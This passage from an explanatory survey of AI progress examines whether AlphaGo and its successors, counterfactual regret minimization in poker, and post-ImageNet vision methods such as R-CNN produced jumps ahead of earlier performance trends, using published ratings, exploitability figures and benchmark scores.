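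In December 2014, two teams independently trained deep convolutional networks to predict an expert's next move. According to Lee and colleagues, the first team's network was right 41% to 44% of the time, and DeepMind's was right 55% of the time. DeepMind then built AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team fed the board to the network as if it were an image of 19 by 19 pixels, using a design similar to the networks that had succeeded in image recognition. The team included Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to build AlexNet. Researchers had tried small convolutional networks for Go years before, but those had not come close to the best programs on the full board.

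AlphaGo kept the search tree and used two kinds of network to guide it. A policy network suggested moves. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from KGS games, where it learned to predict the human player's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then made a stronger version by having it play earlier copies of itself. Without search, that version won 85% of its games against Pachi, a tree-search program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

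The value network estimated who would win from a given position, which gave Go programs the evaluation function they had lacked. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the outcomes. DeepMind solved this by generating 30 million new positions, each from a different game that the stronger policy network had played against itself. The value network's estimates were then almost as accurate as the average of many roll-outs with that policy network, and took one fifteen-thousandth of the computation.

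At each step down the tree, AlphaGo added each move's average value so far to a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N) and chose the move with the highest total. P is the probability that the policy network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search had visited it. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast roll-out. Either evaluation worked on its own, and AlphaGo beat all other programs even without roll-outs, but the version that used both won at least 95% of its games against the other variants.

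In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. A version running on a single machine also won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. That score corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 Elo points, but one more loss would have reduced the figure to about 960, so such a lopsided score is a poor measure of the gap in strength.

Handicap games give a better measure of AlphaGo's lead. AlphaGo gave its opponents four extra stones and still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. Silver and colleagues treat 230 Elo points, or a 79% chance of winning, as roughly one amateur rank. On that scale, AlphaGo was about 4.9 stones stronger than Crazy Stone and 5.4 stones stronger than Zen. Zen had reached 6 dan three and a half years earlier and had not moved up since. The trend of one stone a year would have added about 3.5 stones in that time, so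 AlphaGo was between one and two years ahead of it. The multi-machine version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which adds nearly another stone.

People who followed computer Go in those years saw the best program improve by five stones at once. Under AI Impacts' formula, this is a small discontinuity because the formula subtracts the years in which the record did not improve. One could instead start a new trend in 2012, but progress since then had been close to zero, so almost any improvement would count as enormous.

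### AlphaGo's successors

DeepMind made its largest gains after this first version. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports ratings for four versions from one tournament. The TPUs in the table are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

| Version | Date | Elo | Gain | Hardware in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui 5–0) | October 2015 | 3,144 | | 176 graphics processors |
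| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol 4–1) | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 4 TPUs |

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It had one network instead of two, took only the positions of the stones as input, and began by playing at random. In each position, the program ran a tree search guided by the network, and the search usually found a better move than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, then used the improved network in the next round of searches. An early version overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and later beat it by 100 games to none. DeepMind later used much the same procedure for Go, chess and shogi in a program called AlphaZero.

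AlphaGo Zero no longer used the expert knowledge that had come back with learned patterns, but it still needed the tree search from 2006. Without search, its network had a rating of 3,055, more than 2,100 points below the full program. In separate tests of the network's design, Silver and colleagues found that a residual network, a type from image recognition, raised the rating by over 600 points compared with the older design, and merging the two networks into one added around 600 more.

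*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May of that year, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games in October against the version that had beaten Ke. Programs had taken more than thirty years to reach superhuman play from beginner level. They have remained stronger than professionals in ordinary play up to 2026.

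### How far ahead of the trend?

In September 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to quantify the whole jump during a written discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could advance abruptly. Yudkowsky regarded AlphaGo as evidence for his view, but Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump.

Christiano first measured progress in stones. He estimated that the best programs of 2012 played at 4 to 5 dan and that the first AlphaGo was four to five stones stronger, and he attributed one of those stones to greater computing power during play. This roughly matched a trend of one stone a year. AlphaGo Zero, which he calls AlphaZero, was about eight stones stronger than the first AlphaGo. After deducting for computing power, he put it five or six years ahead of the trend.

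He then repeated the calculation in Elo points and found this too low. Taking 230 points as one stone, he estimated that earlier programs had improved by about 200 points a year and that AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs:

- 3,200 points at 200 a year is 16 years of progress.
- Five years had passed, so the program was 11 years ahead of schedule.
- More powerful hardware during play accounted for at least two of those years.
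- Ratings from games between related programs tend to exaggerate differences at the top, which calls for a further deduction of uncertain size.

These steps led him to an estimate of seven to nine years. He later added that his best guess, all things considered, was ten years, and conceded that this was much more than five.

The answer is sensitive to the earlier rate of progress. At one stone a year and 230 points per stone, that rate is 230 points a year rather than 200, and this change alone reduces the 11 years to 9. The jump is therefore close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity, and reasonable assumptions can put it on either side.

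The 3,200-point gain also came in stages. About 1,160 points separate the 2012 programs from the first AlphaGo in the table, the version that beat Fan Hui, and the other 2,041 separate that version from AlphaGo Zero. The first stage took about three years and amounted to almost six years of progress at the earlier rate. The first AlphaGo was therefore almost three years ahead of the trend, and its successors gained another eight years on the trend between October 2015 and October 2017. Like tree search before it, the new method increased the rate of improvement more than it raised the record on arrival, although improvement was much faster after the new method than after tree search.

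Yudkowsky objected to using handicap stones to measure the jump. He asked what the history of chess programs would look like in pawn handicaps, and suspected that someone had searched for a scale that made AlphaGo look predictable in hindsight. He thought going from a 5-dan amateur to a top professional in four years was a huge leap. He also wondered whether the earlier programs' amateur ranks depended on special conditions, such as fast games.

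Christiano replied that the graph showing progress of one stone a year was made before AlphaGo, so nobody had chosen it with hindsight. By a "stone" he meant the fixed number of Elo points that corresponds to one stone among amateurs, not an actual handicap. Yudkowsky accepted this explanation. Yudkowsky's suspicion about fast games was partly right, since Zen's account for slower games was one rank below its account for fast games in early 2012, but one rank changes the result by only a year.

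His more general worry about scales is a serious one, as AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol illustrates. In 2012, the best programs needed about four handicap stones against a top professional. Four years later, AlphaGo beat Lee without a handicap. Measured in actual handicap stones, the gain was four or perhaps five in four years, which is close to the old trend. In Elo, AlphaGo Lee was about 1,750 points above Christiano's 2012 level, which is almost nine years of progress at the old rate, so by this measure it arrived about five years early.

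Both can be true if a handicap stone is worth 350 to 440 Elo points near the top instead of 230, which would be expected if stronger players make better use of it. Inflated ratings among DeepMind's own programs could also produce the gap. Elo is the better scale for predicting who wins, but the trend before 2012 was recorded mainly in ranks, so every estimate of AlphaGo's lead depends on a conversion that nobody has measured well across the whole range.

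DeepMind used a different method in 2015, but it also spent far more than earlier developers had. Individuals, pairs and small university groups had written most of the earlier programs, and Christiano argues that Go could improve so much because so few people had invested in it. Lee and colleagues estimate that a team with four graphics processors would have needed about a year to train AlphaGo's networks and more than six years to generate the games for the value network, even if every setting had been right the first time. A small group that had the same idea in 2012 could probably have built a strong move predictor, but not all of AlphaGo.

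## Poker: counterfactual regret minimization

Poker players hide their cards, so the kind of search that works in chess and Go, where both players see the whole board, does not work in poker. Since 2007, the best programs have mostly relied on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) instead. A CFR program plays against itself and records how much better each alternative action would have done.

Most of the research concerns two-player Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and both share up to five public cards. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. Bet sizes are fixed in the limit version, while in the no-limit version players can bet any amount up to all their chips.

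### Why chess-style search fails

In poker, the value of a position depends on the strategy that led to it, so a chess-style evaluation function, which gives each position a single value, doesn't work.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Suppose one player chooses secretly and the other then responds. A program that looks one move ahead has to score the position after "rock". If it assumes the opponent will pick each option a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors all score zero. Always playing rock then looks as good as anything else, but an opponent who noticed would play paper and win every time.

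If a poker player bets only with very strong hands, opponents learn to fold, and those hands earn little. The value of betting with a strong hand therefore depends on how often the player bluffs with a weak one.

Poker researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing their own. Two-player poker is zero-sum (one player wins what the other loses), so an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average against anyone if the players take turns as dealer. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses than an equilibrium strategy would, when each faces an opponent who plays the best counter to it. The usual unit is a thousandth of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand, or mbb. Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

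Early programs followed experts' rules about when to fold, call or raise. From the 1990s, researchers could also compute equilibria by linear programming, a way to optimise a quantity under constraints, but only for games much smaller than limit hold'em, which has about 10^18 states. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, Billings, Burch and colleagues (2003) replaced limit hold'em with models of about 10^7 states. Researchers in this period simplified the game by treating similar hands as identical, restricting the betting or fixing the first round's decisions in advance. One of the resulting programs, PsOpti4, was still the core of the program that won the first Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2006.

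Linear programming could not solve much larger games, because its memory use grows with the square of the number of decision points. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) recall that two leading researchers, Koller and Pfeffer, wrote in 1997 that nobody was likely to ever solve full-scale poker.

### Regret matching

CFR builds on regret matching, a rule for repeated decisions. After each round, the player works out what each action would have earned and subtracts what their actual mix of actions earned on average. The difference is that action's regret, which the player adds to a running total for the action. In the next round, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, all actions are equally likely.

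Suppose the totals are 3 for raising, 1 for calling and −2 for folding. The positive totals add up to 4, so the player raises with probability 3/4, calls with probability 1/4 and never folds. In the next round, raising would lose one chip, calling would win one and folding would earn nothing. The player's mix earns 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5 on average, and the totals change as follows:

| Action | Total regret | Probability | Would have earned | Added regret | New total | New probability |
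|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 3 | 0.75 | −1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Call | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Fold | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

Folding would have done better than the mix, but its total regret is still negative, so the player still avoids it. Under this rule, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. The guarantee comes from work in game theory that the mathematician David Blackwell did long before anyone applied it to full-scale poker.

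### From one decision to a whole game

A complete poker strategy has to cover every situation that could arise. In principle, a program could treat each complete strategy as one action and apply regret matching to the whole list. But even Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards, has more than 10^86 deterministic strategies.

In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that a program can keep separate regrets at each decision point instead. A decision point is defined by what the player knows, namely their own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. It covers many possible states of the game, because the opponent could hold many different hands. On each pass through the game, called an iteration, the regret for an action changes by

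added regret = p × (value of always taking the action here − value of the current strategy here)

Here p is the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to this decision if the player did everything possible to reach it. If p is 0.1 and raising would earn 20 chips more than the current strategy, the regret for raising grows by 2. The regret is "counterfactual" because p ignores how likely the player is to choose the actions that lead to the decision. If p included that likelihood, a program that had stopped entering some situation would learn nothing more about it, even if stopping was a mistake.

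Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets over all decision points. A program can therefore reduce overall regret by running regret matching separately at each decision point.

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret on both sides leads to an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 has won v chips per hand on average, and each player's average regret is at most ε. No fixed strategy could have earned player 1 more than v + ε against the strategies player 2 actually used. Likewise, no fixed strategy of player 2 could have held player 1 below v − ε. If both players adopt the average of all the strategies they have used, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching. The averaging is necessary because the current strategies may keep cycling, for example from rock to paper to scissors, while their average approaches playing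 each a third of the time.

The proof also limits how slowly this can happen:

average regret ≤ Δ × N × √A / √T

Δ is the gap between the best and worst possible results, N is the number of the player's decision points, A is the largest number of actions at any of them, and T is the number of iterations. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. For the largest game in the 2007 experiments, the bound is more than a thousand times Δ, so it guarantees nothing. Zinkevich and colleagues proved a tighter bound for poker, and the program did much better in practice than the general bound suggests.

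### Solving limit hold'em

The largest game in "Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information" (2007) had 1.65 × 10^12 states, compared with about 10^10 for rival methods of the time. It was a simplified version of hold'em that kept the real betting rules but sorted hands into ten groups in each round. Two billion iterations took less than 14 days on four processors. The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 2.2 mbb within the simplified game, but a perfect opponent could win far more in real hold'em by exploiting the simplification.

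In full limit hold'em, the CFR program beat PsOpti4 by 55 mbb and S2298, which came from one of the rival methods, by 36 mbb. A smaller CFR program, about the same size as S2298, beat S2298 by 17 mbb. So roughly half of the larger program's lead over S2298 came from solving a larger game, which CFR made possible because its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of decision points.

Until 2011, nobody could calculate exploitability in the real game. Bowling and colleagues later did so for the University of Alberta's earlier programs, and also measured how much each one lost to Cepheus, their nearly perfect program:

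| Program | Year | Exploitability (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 2003 | not computed | 74.9 |
| Polaris | 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

The 2009 program lost less to Cepheus than its predecessor did but was far more exploitable. Its developers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed more detail but removed the guarantee. Match results alone would not have revealed the increase in exploitability. Polaris narrowly lost a match against human professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008.

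Cepheus used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero. In the earlier example, folding would start from 0 instead of −2, so its new total would be 0.5 and the program would immediately fold 9% of the time. CFR+ can therefore return quickly to an action that used to look bad. Bowling's team also compressed the data and divided the game among 200 computers, which ran for 68.5 days.

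Someone who played perfectly against Cepheus for 12 hours a day over 70 years still couldn't be statistically confident of being ahead, so Bowling and colleagues call heads-up limit Texas hold'em "essentially weakly solved". Later programs can't overturn this result, and it still stands in 2026.

### No-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, compared with about 10^14 in the limit game. Early programs rounded bets to a few sizes, grouped similar hands, and computed a complete strategy in advance. One of them, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb in 2015. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that several programs of this type, including leading entries from the 2016 competition, could lose more than 3,000 mbb to an opponent who knew their strategies, about four times what they would lose by folding every hand.

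DeepStack computes a new strategy each time it has to act. It tracks how likely it would be to hold each possible hand, given its play so far, and how much each of the opponent's possible hands could be worth. It then runs CFR over the next few actions and uses a neural network to estimate the value of every hand beyond that point. This solves the problem of scoring positions because the network's input includes the probabilities of both players' hands, so its estimates change with the strategy.

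Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm developed independently, first computed a rough strategy for the whole game with a form of CFR. From the third betting round onwards, it worked out a more detailed strategy during play. Overnight, it added responses to bet sizes that its human opponents had often used.

Pluribus extended the approach to six players, combining a strategy learned from self-play with a limited search at the table.

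| Program | Year | Opponents | Hands | Program's margin (mbb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | +492 |
| Libratus | 2017 | 4 two-player specialists | 120,000 | +147 |
| Pluribus | 2019 | 13 professionals, five at a table with one program | 10,000 | +48 |
| Pluribus | 2019 | 2 professionals, each with five copies of the program | 10,000 | +32 |

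The margins don't show which program was stronger, because their opponents and games differed. Only 11 of DeepStack's opponents finished the requested 3,000 hands, and its estimated margin against them was 394 mbb. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game and that nobody had shown it beating earlier leading programs. Libratus played a much longer match against four specialists and beat each of them.

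The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Its margin of 48 mbb has a standard error of 25, so a two-sided 95% interval just includes zero, although the result is significant under the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm used. With more than two players, CFR is no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing. Pluribus's initial strategy took only eight days to compute on one server and cost about $144 in rented computing.

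### Was poker a catch-up jump?

CFR's arrival in 2007 does not fit the definition of a catch-up jump, because the method that improved the record came mostly from poker research itself. Regret matching came from game theory, but applying it to full-scale poker first required breaking the overall regret down by decision, which Zinkevich and colleagues did while working on poker.

The size of the initial step is hard to measure. The largest solvable games grew from about 10^7 states in 2003 to 10^10 with the rival methods of 2007, and CFR added another factor of 100. At the earlier exponential rate, that increase would have taken a little under three years. Actual play seems to have improved little between PsOpti4 in 2003 and the 2006 competition, and the loss to Cepheus was then much lower in 2007. But S2298 had already beaten PsOpti4 by 28 mbb, so CFR doesn't account for the whole improvement.

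Over the following years, dozens of research groups and hobbyists worked on limit hold'em, and a yearly competition encouraged them to enter new ideas quickly. The lowest exploitability achieved fell by a factor of about seven between 2007 and 2012. Cepheus then cut it by a factor of 38 in two years. AI Impacts' formula puts Cepheus seven years ahead of the trend on a logarithmic scale, but more than a year behind it on the raw scale because little exploitability was left to remove. Cepheus also used about 6,000 times as much processor time as the largest 2007 program, so the seven-year lead reflects more computation as well as a better algorithm.

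No-limit hold'em is a stronger candidate for sudden catch-up. Professionals beat Claudico by 91 mbb in 2015 and lost to Libratus by 147 mbb less than two years later. Libratus also beat the 2016 computer champion by 63 mbb, whereas that champion had beaten its two closest rivals by only 12 and 24 mbb. Most of the improvement came from search during play, since Libratus's precomputed strategy alone lost to the champion by 8 mbb, within the margin of error.

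Search of this kind and learned evaluation functions like DeepStack's had already succeeded in chess and Go, but poker researchers couldn't simply copy either method. According to Moravčík and colleagues, nobody before DeepStack had a theoretically sound way to search to a limited depth in games with hidden information. Bringing these methods to poker therefore depended on new work within the field. With only one earlier match against professionals, there is also no trend against which to measure a jump.

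### Use outside poker

CFR has worked in different forms of poker. By 2019, every competitive Texas hold'em program had used some version of it for at least six years. Brown and Sandholm argue that Libratus's techniques would also suit negotiation, cybersecurity and other problems with hidden information, although their experiments cover only poker. Bowling and colleagues mention using CFR to make decisions that are robust to uncertainty even when there is no opponent, with possible applications in medicine.

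Other hidden-information games can be harder for these methods. A hold'em player has only 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, so a program can consider each pair separately. This takes much more computation when players have more hidden information or when more people play. The programs that beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II learned through other forms of self-play. Brown and Sandholm report that people later learned to beat those programs, and suggest this may be because their training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium.

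## Computer vision after ImageNet: detection, segmentation and faces

After 2012, computer vision researchers could often take a network trained on ImageNet and use it for a different task, whereas poker researchers had to develop most of their method themselves. If each visual task counts as a separate domain, these were cases of importing a method, and there were enough of them to check whether records usually jumped afterwards.

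Many of the records come from the PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge, a yearly contest that ended in 2012 and covered 20 kinds of object, such as cars, cats and sofas. In detection, a program has to draw a box around each object and give each box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. The program's average precision for a class is high if it finds most of the objects and gives its false alarms low scores. The mean over all classes is its mean average precision (mAP), which ranges from 0 to 100%.

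### The engineered pipeline

Before 2012, most vision programs worked in three stages. They first computed hand-designed features, which mostly described gradients, or changes in brightness between neighboring pixels. A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), for example, divides the picture into small blocks and adds up the strength of the brightness changes in each direction within each block. This preserves the shape of edges but makes their exact position and the lighting less important. The programs then pooled the features over larger areas, for instance by counting how often each of several thousand typical patches occurred. Finally, a simple classifier such as a support vector machine (SVM) used a weighted sum of the pooled features to score each class.

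The standard program for detection was the deformable part model. To find bicycles, it might use a coarse template for the whole outline and finer templates for parts such as the wheels. The parts can move relative to the outline, because bicycles differ and cameras see them from different angles, but the program deducts points for unusual positions:

score = match of the whole template + sum over parts of (match of the part − penalty for its displacement)

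The program computes this score at every position and at many sizes. It then discards boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one and adjusts the remaining scores according to what else it has detected in the picture.

Pedro Felzenszwalb, who developed the model with colleagues, led teams that were joint winners in 2008 and 2009, and many later entrants built on their code. The winning mAP rose from 17% in 2007 to 23%, 28%, 37% and 41% over the next four years, and was still 41% in 2012. The test images changed over these years, but Everingham, Eslami and colleagues also found a gradual rise from 2009 to 2012 on a fixed set of images (*The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*). By the end, the best entries combined many kinds of features and classifiers.

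The contest may have contributed to the plateau. Everingham, Eslami and the other organisers say that entrants could do well by improving slightly on the previous year's winner. New methods could disappear before they matured because they did not yet beat the established ones.

### R-CNN

At the workshop for the 2012 ImageNet contest, researchers argued about whether AlexNet's success would carry over to detection. A convolutional network of that kind gave one answer for a whole picture, and VOC had only 11,540 pictures for training, far too few for a network of AlexNet's size. About a year later, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, presented a system called R-CNN that got around both problems. It processes a picture in five steps:

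1. *Proposals.* An existing algorithm called selective search divides the picture into segments in several ways and suggests about 2,000 boxes that might contain an object.
2. *Warping.* The program stretches or squeezes the contents of each box to 227 by 227 pixels, the only size the network accepts.
3. *Features.* A network with AlexNet's design turns each warped image into a list of 4,096 numbers.
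4. *Classification.* A separate SVM for each of the 20 classes scores the list.
5. *Clean-up.* The program discards boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box of the same class, and a small regression model corrects the edges of the others.

Girshick's team first trained the network with ImageNet's labels, which show what is in a picture but not where. They then replaced its 1,000-output last layer with one that had 21 outputs, for the 20 VOC classes and the background. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, they continued training on warped boxes from VOC, changing the parameters in smaller steps so that the network kept most of what it had learned.

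The results on the 2007 test images show how much each part contributed:

| System | mAP on VOC 2007 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | 33.7% | |
| R-CNN with ImageNet training only | 46.2% | 12.5 |
| With fine-tuning on VOC | 54.2% | 8.0 |
| With corrected box edges | 58.5% | 4.3 |
| With a deeper network from 2014 | 66.0% | 7.5 |

Borrowed features account for less than half of the total gain. Girshick and colleagues report 48% for an earlier version of the system, which already beat the part model by a wide margin. Refinements and a deeper network added another 18 points in about a year.

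A comparison on the 2010 images shows the network's own contribution more clearly. A University of Amsterdam system used the same selective search algorithm but described each box with hand-designed features, and reached 35.1%. R-CNN reached 50.2% without correcting the edges of its boxes. Since both systems started from the same kind of proposals, the 15-point difference must come from the features, the classifiers and the additional training photographs. Girshick and colleagues also checked whether the test pictures were among the ImageNet images used to train the network, and found near-duplicates for less than 1% of the 2007 images and 1.5% of the 2012 images.

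On the 2012 test, R-CNN scored 53.3%, compared with 40.9% for the contest winner. The record had risen by about 4.8 points a year between 2007 and 2012, and at that rate the 12.4-point gain would have taken 2.6 years. It took about a year and a half, so R-CNN was only about one year ahead of the trend. At the slower rate of two points a year since 2010, it was more than four years ahead. The lead cannot be calculated from the last year before R-CNN alone, because the record did not move in that year.

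Researchers also had to find a good way to use the network. One rival team trained a network to predict box coordinates directly, and it scored 30.5% on VOC 2007, less than the part model. Another network, OverFeat, classified a regular grid of windows instead of selected regions. On ImageNet's 200-class detection test, OverFeat scored 24.3% and R-CNN scored 31.4%. Most of the other leading entries also used convolutional networks, and their results varied widely. Researchers therefore spent some of the delay after AlexNet developing a method, rather than overlooking one that was ready to use.

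### One network, many tasks

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) came closest to a controlled comparison across tasks in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*. They used the released version of OverFeat without retraining it. For each classification task, they fed its 4,096 features to a linear SVM and compared the results with published systems that specialists had tuned for that task. For image retrieval, which involves finding other pictures of the same building or object, they just measured the distance between features.

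| Task | Best engineered system | Plain network features | With extra processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (VOC 2007) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flower species | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| Attributes of people | 69.9 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| Retrieval: Oxford buildings | 81.7 | 32.2 | 68.0 |
| Retrieval: Paris buildings | 78.2 | 49.5 | 79.5 |
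| Retrieval: sculptures | 45.4 | 24.1 | 42.3 |
| Retrieval: holiday photographs | 82.2 | 64.2 | 84.3 |

The scores are percentages, measuring either accuracy or mean average precision (mAP). For classification, the extra processing mainly meant adding cropped and rotated copies of the training pictures. For retrieval, it included compressing and rescaling the features with standard methods and, for buildings and sculptures, comparing parts of pictures.

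Without this processing, the network lost to the best engineered system on three of the five classification tasks and all four retrieval tasks in the table. With it, the network won all five classification tasks by three to six points, but still lost on two retrieval tasks, Oxford buildings and sculptures. The Oxford buildings look much alike, and ImageNet training does little to train a network to distinguish them. Razavian's team left out retrieval systems that check whether the geometry of two pictures matches, because they did not expect the network to beat those systems.

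Some of these records had been rising quickly without neural networks. Among the systems that Razavian and colleagues list, the best accuracy on indoor scenes rose from 37.9% in 2012 to 64.0% in 2013, and the best on birds rose from 28.2% to 56.8%. The network added about five points to each soon afterwards, much less than hand-engineered systems had gained in the previous year. Neither of the network's gains counts as a jump by AI Impacts' formula.

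The network still saved a great deal of work. The best engineered system for scenes needed weeks to select and train its part detectors, and another engineered system described each picture with more than 200,000 numbers. One network trained for a different purpose could replace several such pipelines. *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2014) also combined the two approaches, applying network features to the regions that an engineered part detector had found, and reached 65.0% on birds, higher than either approach alone.

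The comparison doesn't control for data. The network was trained on ImageNet photographs that most competing systems had not used, but several competing systems used annotations that the network lacked, such as the positions of a bird's beak and wings or the outline of a flower. A stricter test would give both kinds of system the same pictures and annotations.

### Segmentation, faces and pose

The next table compares detection with three other tasks. In segmentation, a program labels every pixel with a class, and its score is again the shared area divided by the combined area. Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In pose estimation, a program locates a person's joints.

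| Task and measure | Best engineered system | Earlier progress | First clear lead for a network | Time after AlexNet | Later network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, VOC 2012 | 40.9% (2012) | 4.8 points a year since 2007 | 53.3% | 1 to 1½ years | 62% (2014) |
| Segmentation, VOC 2012 | 47.5% (2012) | about 4 points a year | 62.2% (2014) | 2 years | 71.6% (2015) |
| Face verification, Labeled Faces in the Wild | 96.3% (2013) | about 3 points in the last year | 97.35% (2014) | 1½ years | 99.6% (2015) |
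| Joints within a set distance, MPII | 44% (2013 system) | no earlier record on this test | 80% (2014) | about 2 years | 91% (2016) |

Everingham and colleagues describe steady and significant gains in segmentation each year, although part of the 2012 gain may have come from a 30% increase in training data. Only three organisations took part that year, perhaps because newcomers could no longer match the established methods.

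The first attempt to use ImageNet features for segmentation barely improved results. Girshick's team took the candidate regions from the leading engineered system and replaced its features with their own. They scored 47.9% on the 2011 test, against the original's 47.6%, which they consider a tie. They had not fine-tuned the network for this task, and it was built to process rectangles rather than irregular shapes. The record rose much more in late 2014, when another Berkeley team adapted a network to label every pixel of a picture in one pass. It scored 62.2%, 14.7 points above the best result from 2012. At four points a year, that gain would have taken 3.7 years instead of about two.

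Face recognition was not a lagging domain in 2014 either. Engineered systems had reduced the error rate on Labeled Faces in the Wild from about 6.7% in 2012 to 3.7% in late 2013. A few months later, Facebook's DeepFace, a network trained on about four million photographs, reduced it to 2.65%, close to the human error rate of 2.5% and roughly in line with the previous trend. DeepFace also relied on an engineered first step that used a three-dimensional face model to turn each face to the front. Google's FaceNet cut the error rate to about 0.4% in 2015, a much larger improvement than DeepFace's.

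Pose estimation also took more than one attempt. In December 2013, Google's DeepPose predicted the coordinates of joints directly. On a test using sports photographs, it located about 61% of limbs correctly, only about two points more than the best engineered system. Later networks instead produced a map for each joint, showing how likely it was to be at each point in the picture. One of these reached 80% on the MPII test, where a leading engineered system from 2013 scored 44%. This gain was large even if specialists could have built a better engineered system for MPII, but it can't be converted into years of progress, because a single score doesn't show how fast engineered systems were improving.

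Detection is therefore the only one of these four tasks whose record clearly shows a plateau followed by a jump, and the size of the jump depends on which earlier years one counts. In all four tasks, further large gains followed within about two years of the first clear lead, so a forecast of a single jump and then a return to the old rate would have been wrong each time.

### The engineered parts that remained

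R-CNN placed a learned feature extractor inside an otherwise familiar pipeline, a combination of classical tools and deep learning that Girshick's team described as natural. They also tested replacing the SVMs that classified the boxes with the network's own output layer, and the score on VOC 2007 fell from 54.2% to 50.9%. They suspected that better training would close most of this gap.

Selective search limited both accuracy and speed. It proposed a suitable box for 91.6% of the objects in ImageNet's detection pictures, so the network had no good box for the rest. Computing the proposals and features took 13 seconds per picture on a graphics processor. In 2015, a successor, Faster R-CNN, replaced selective search with a small network that shares most of its computation with the detector. The rule for discarding overlapping boxes remained in use longer. In 2020, Facebook researchers published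 DETR, a transformer-based detector that learns to avoid duplicates by itself, but many detectors continued to use the old rule.

### Vision in 2026

Specialised vision networks now face competition from general multimodal models, which handle both text and images and perform many tasks on request. *Youtu-VL* (2026) describes a model that detects and counts objects and estimates depth. It also predicts the coordinates of joints directly, without a component designed for pose, and performs comparably to specialised systems. The same direct approach brought only a small gain when DeepPose used it in 2013.

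General models do best against specialists that were not trained on the kind of pictures in the test. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) tests Vision Banana, an image generator adapted to give its answers as pictures. On Cityscapes, a segmentation test with street scenes, Vision Banana scores 69.9% and the specialised segmentation model SAM 3 scores 65.2%, both without training on that dataset. But a specialist trained on Cityscapes scores 84.2%.

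Vision Banana's 4.7-point lead over SAM 3 is not a large jump either. The best 2023 model in the same comparison scored 52.0%, and the record among models not trained on Cityscapes rose by about 6.6 points a year from then until SAM 3 in 2025. At that rate, 4.7 points is between eight and nine months of progress.

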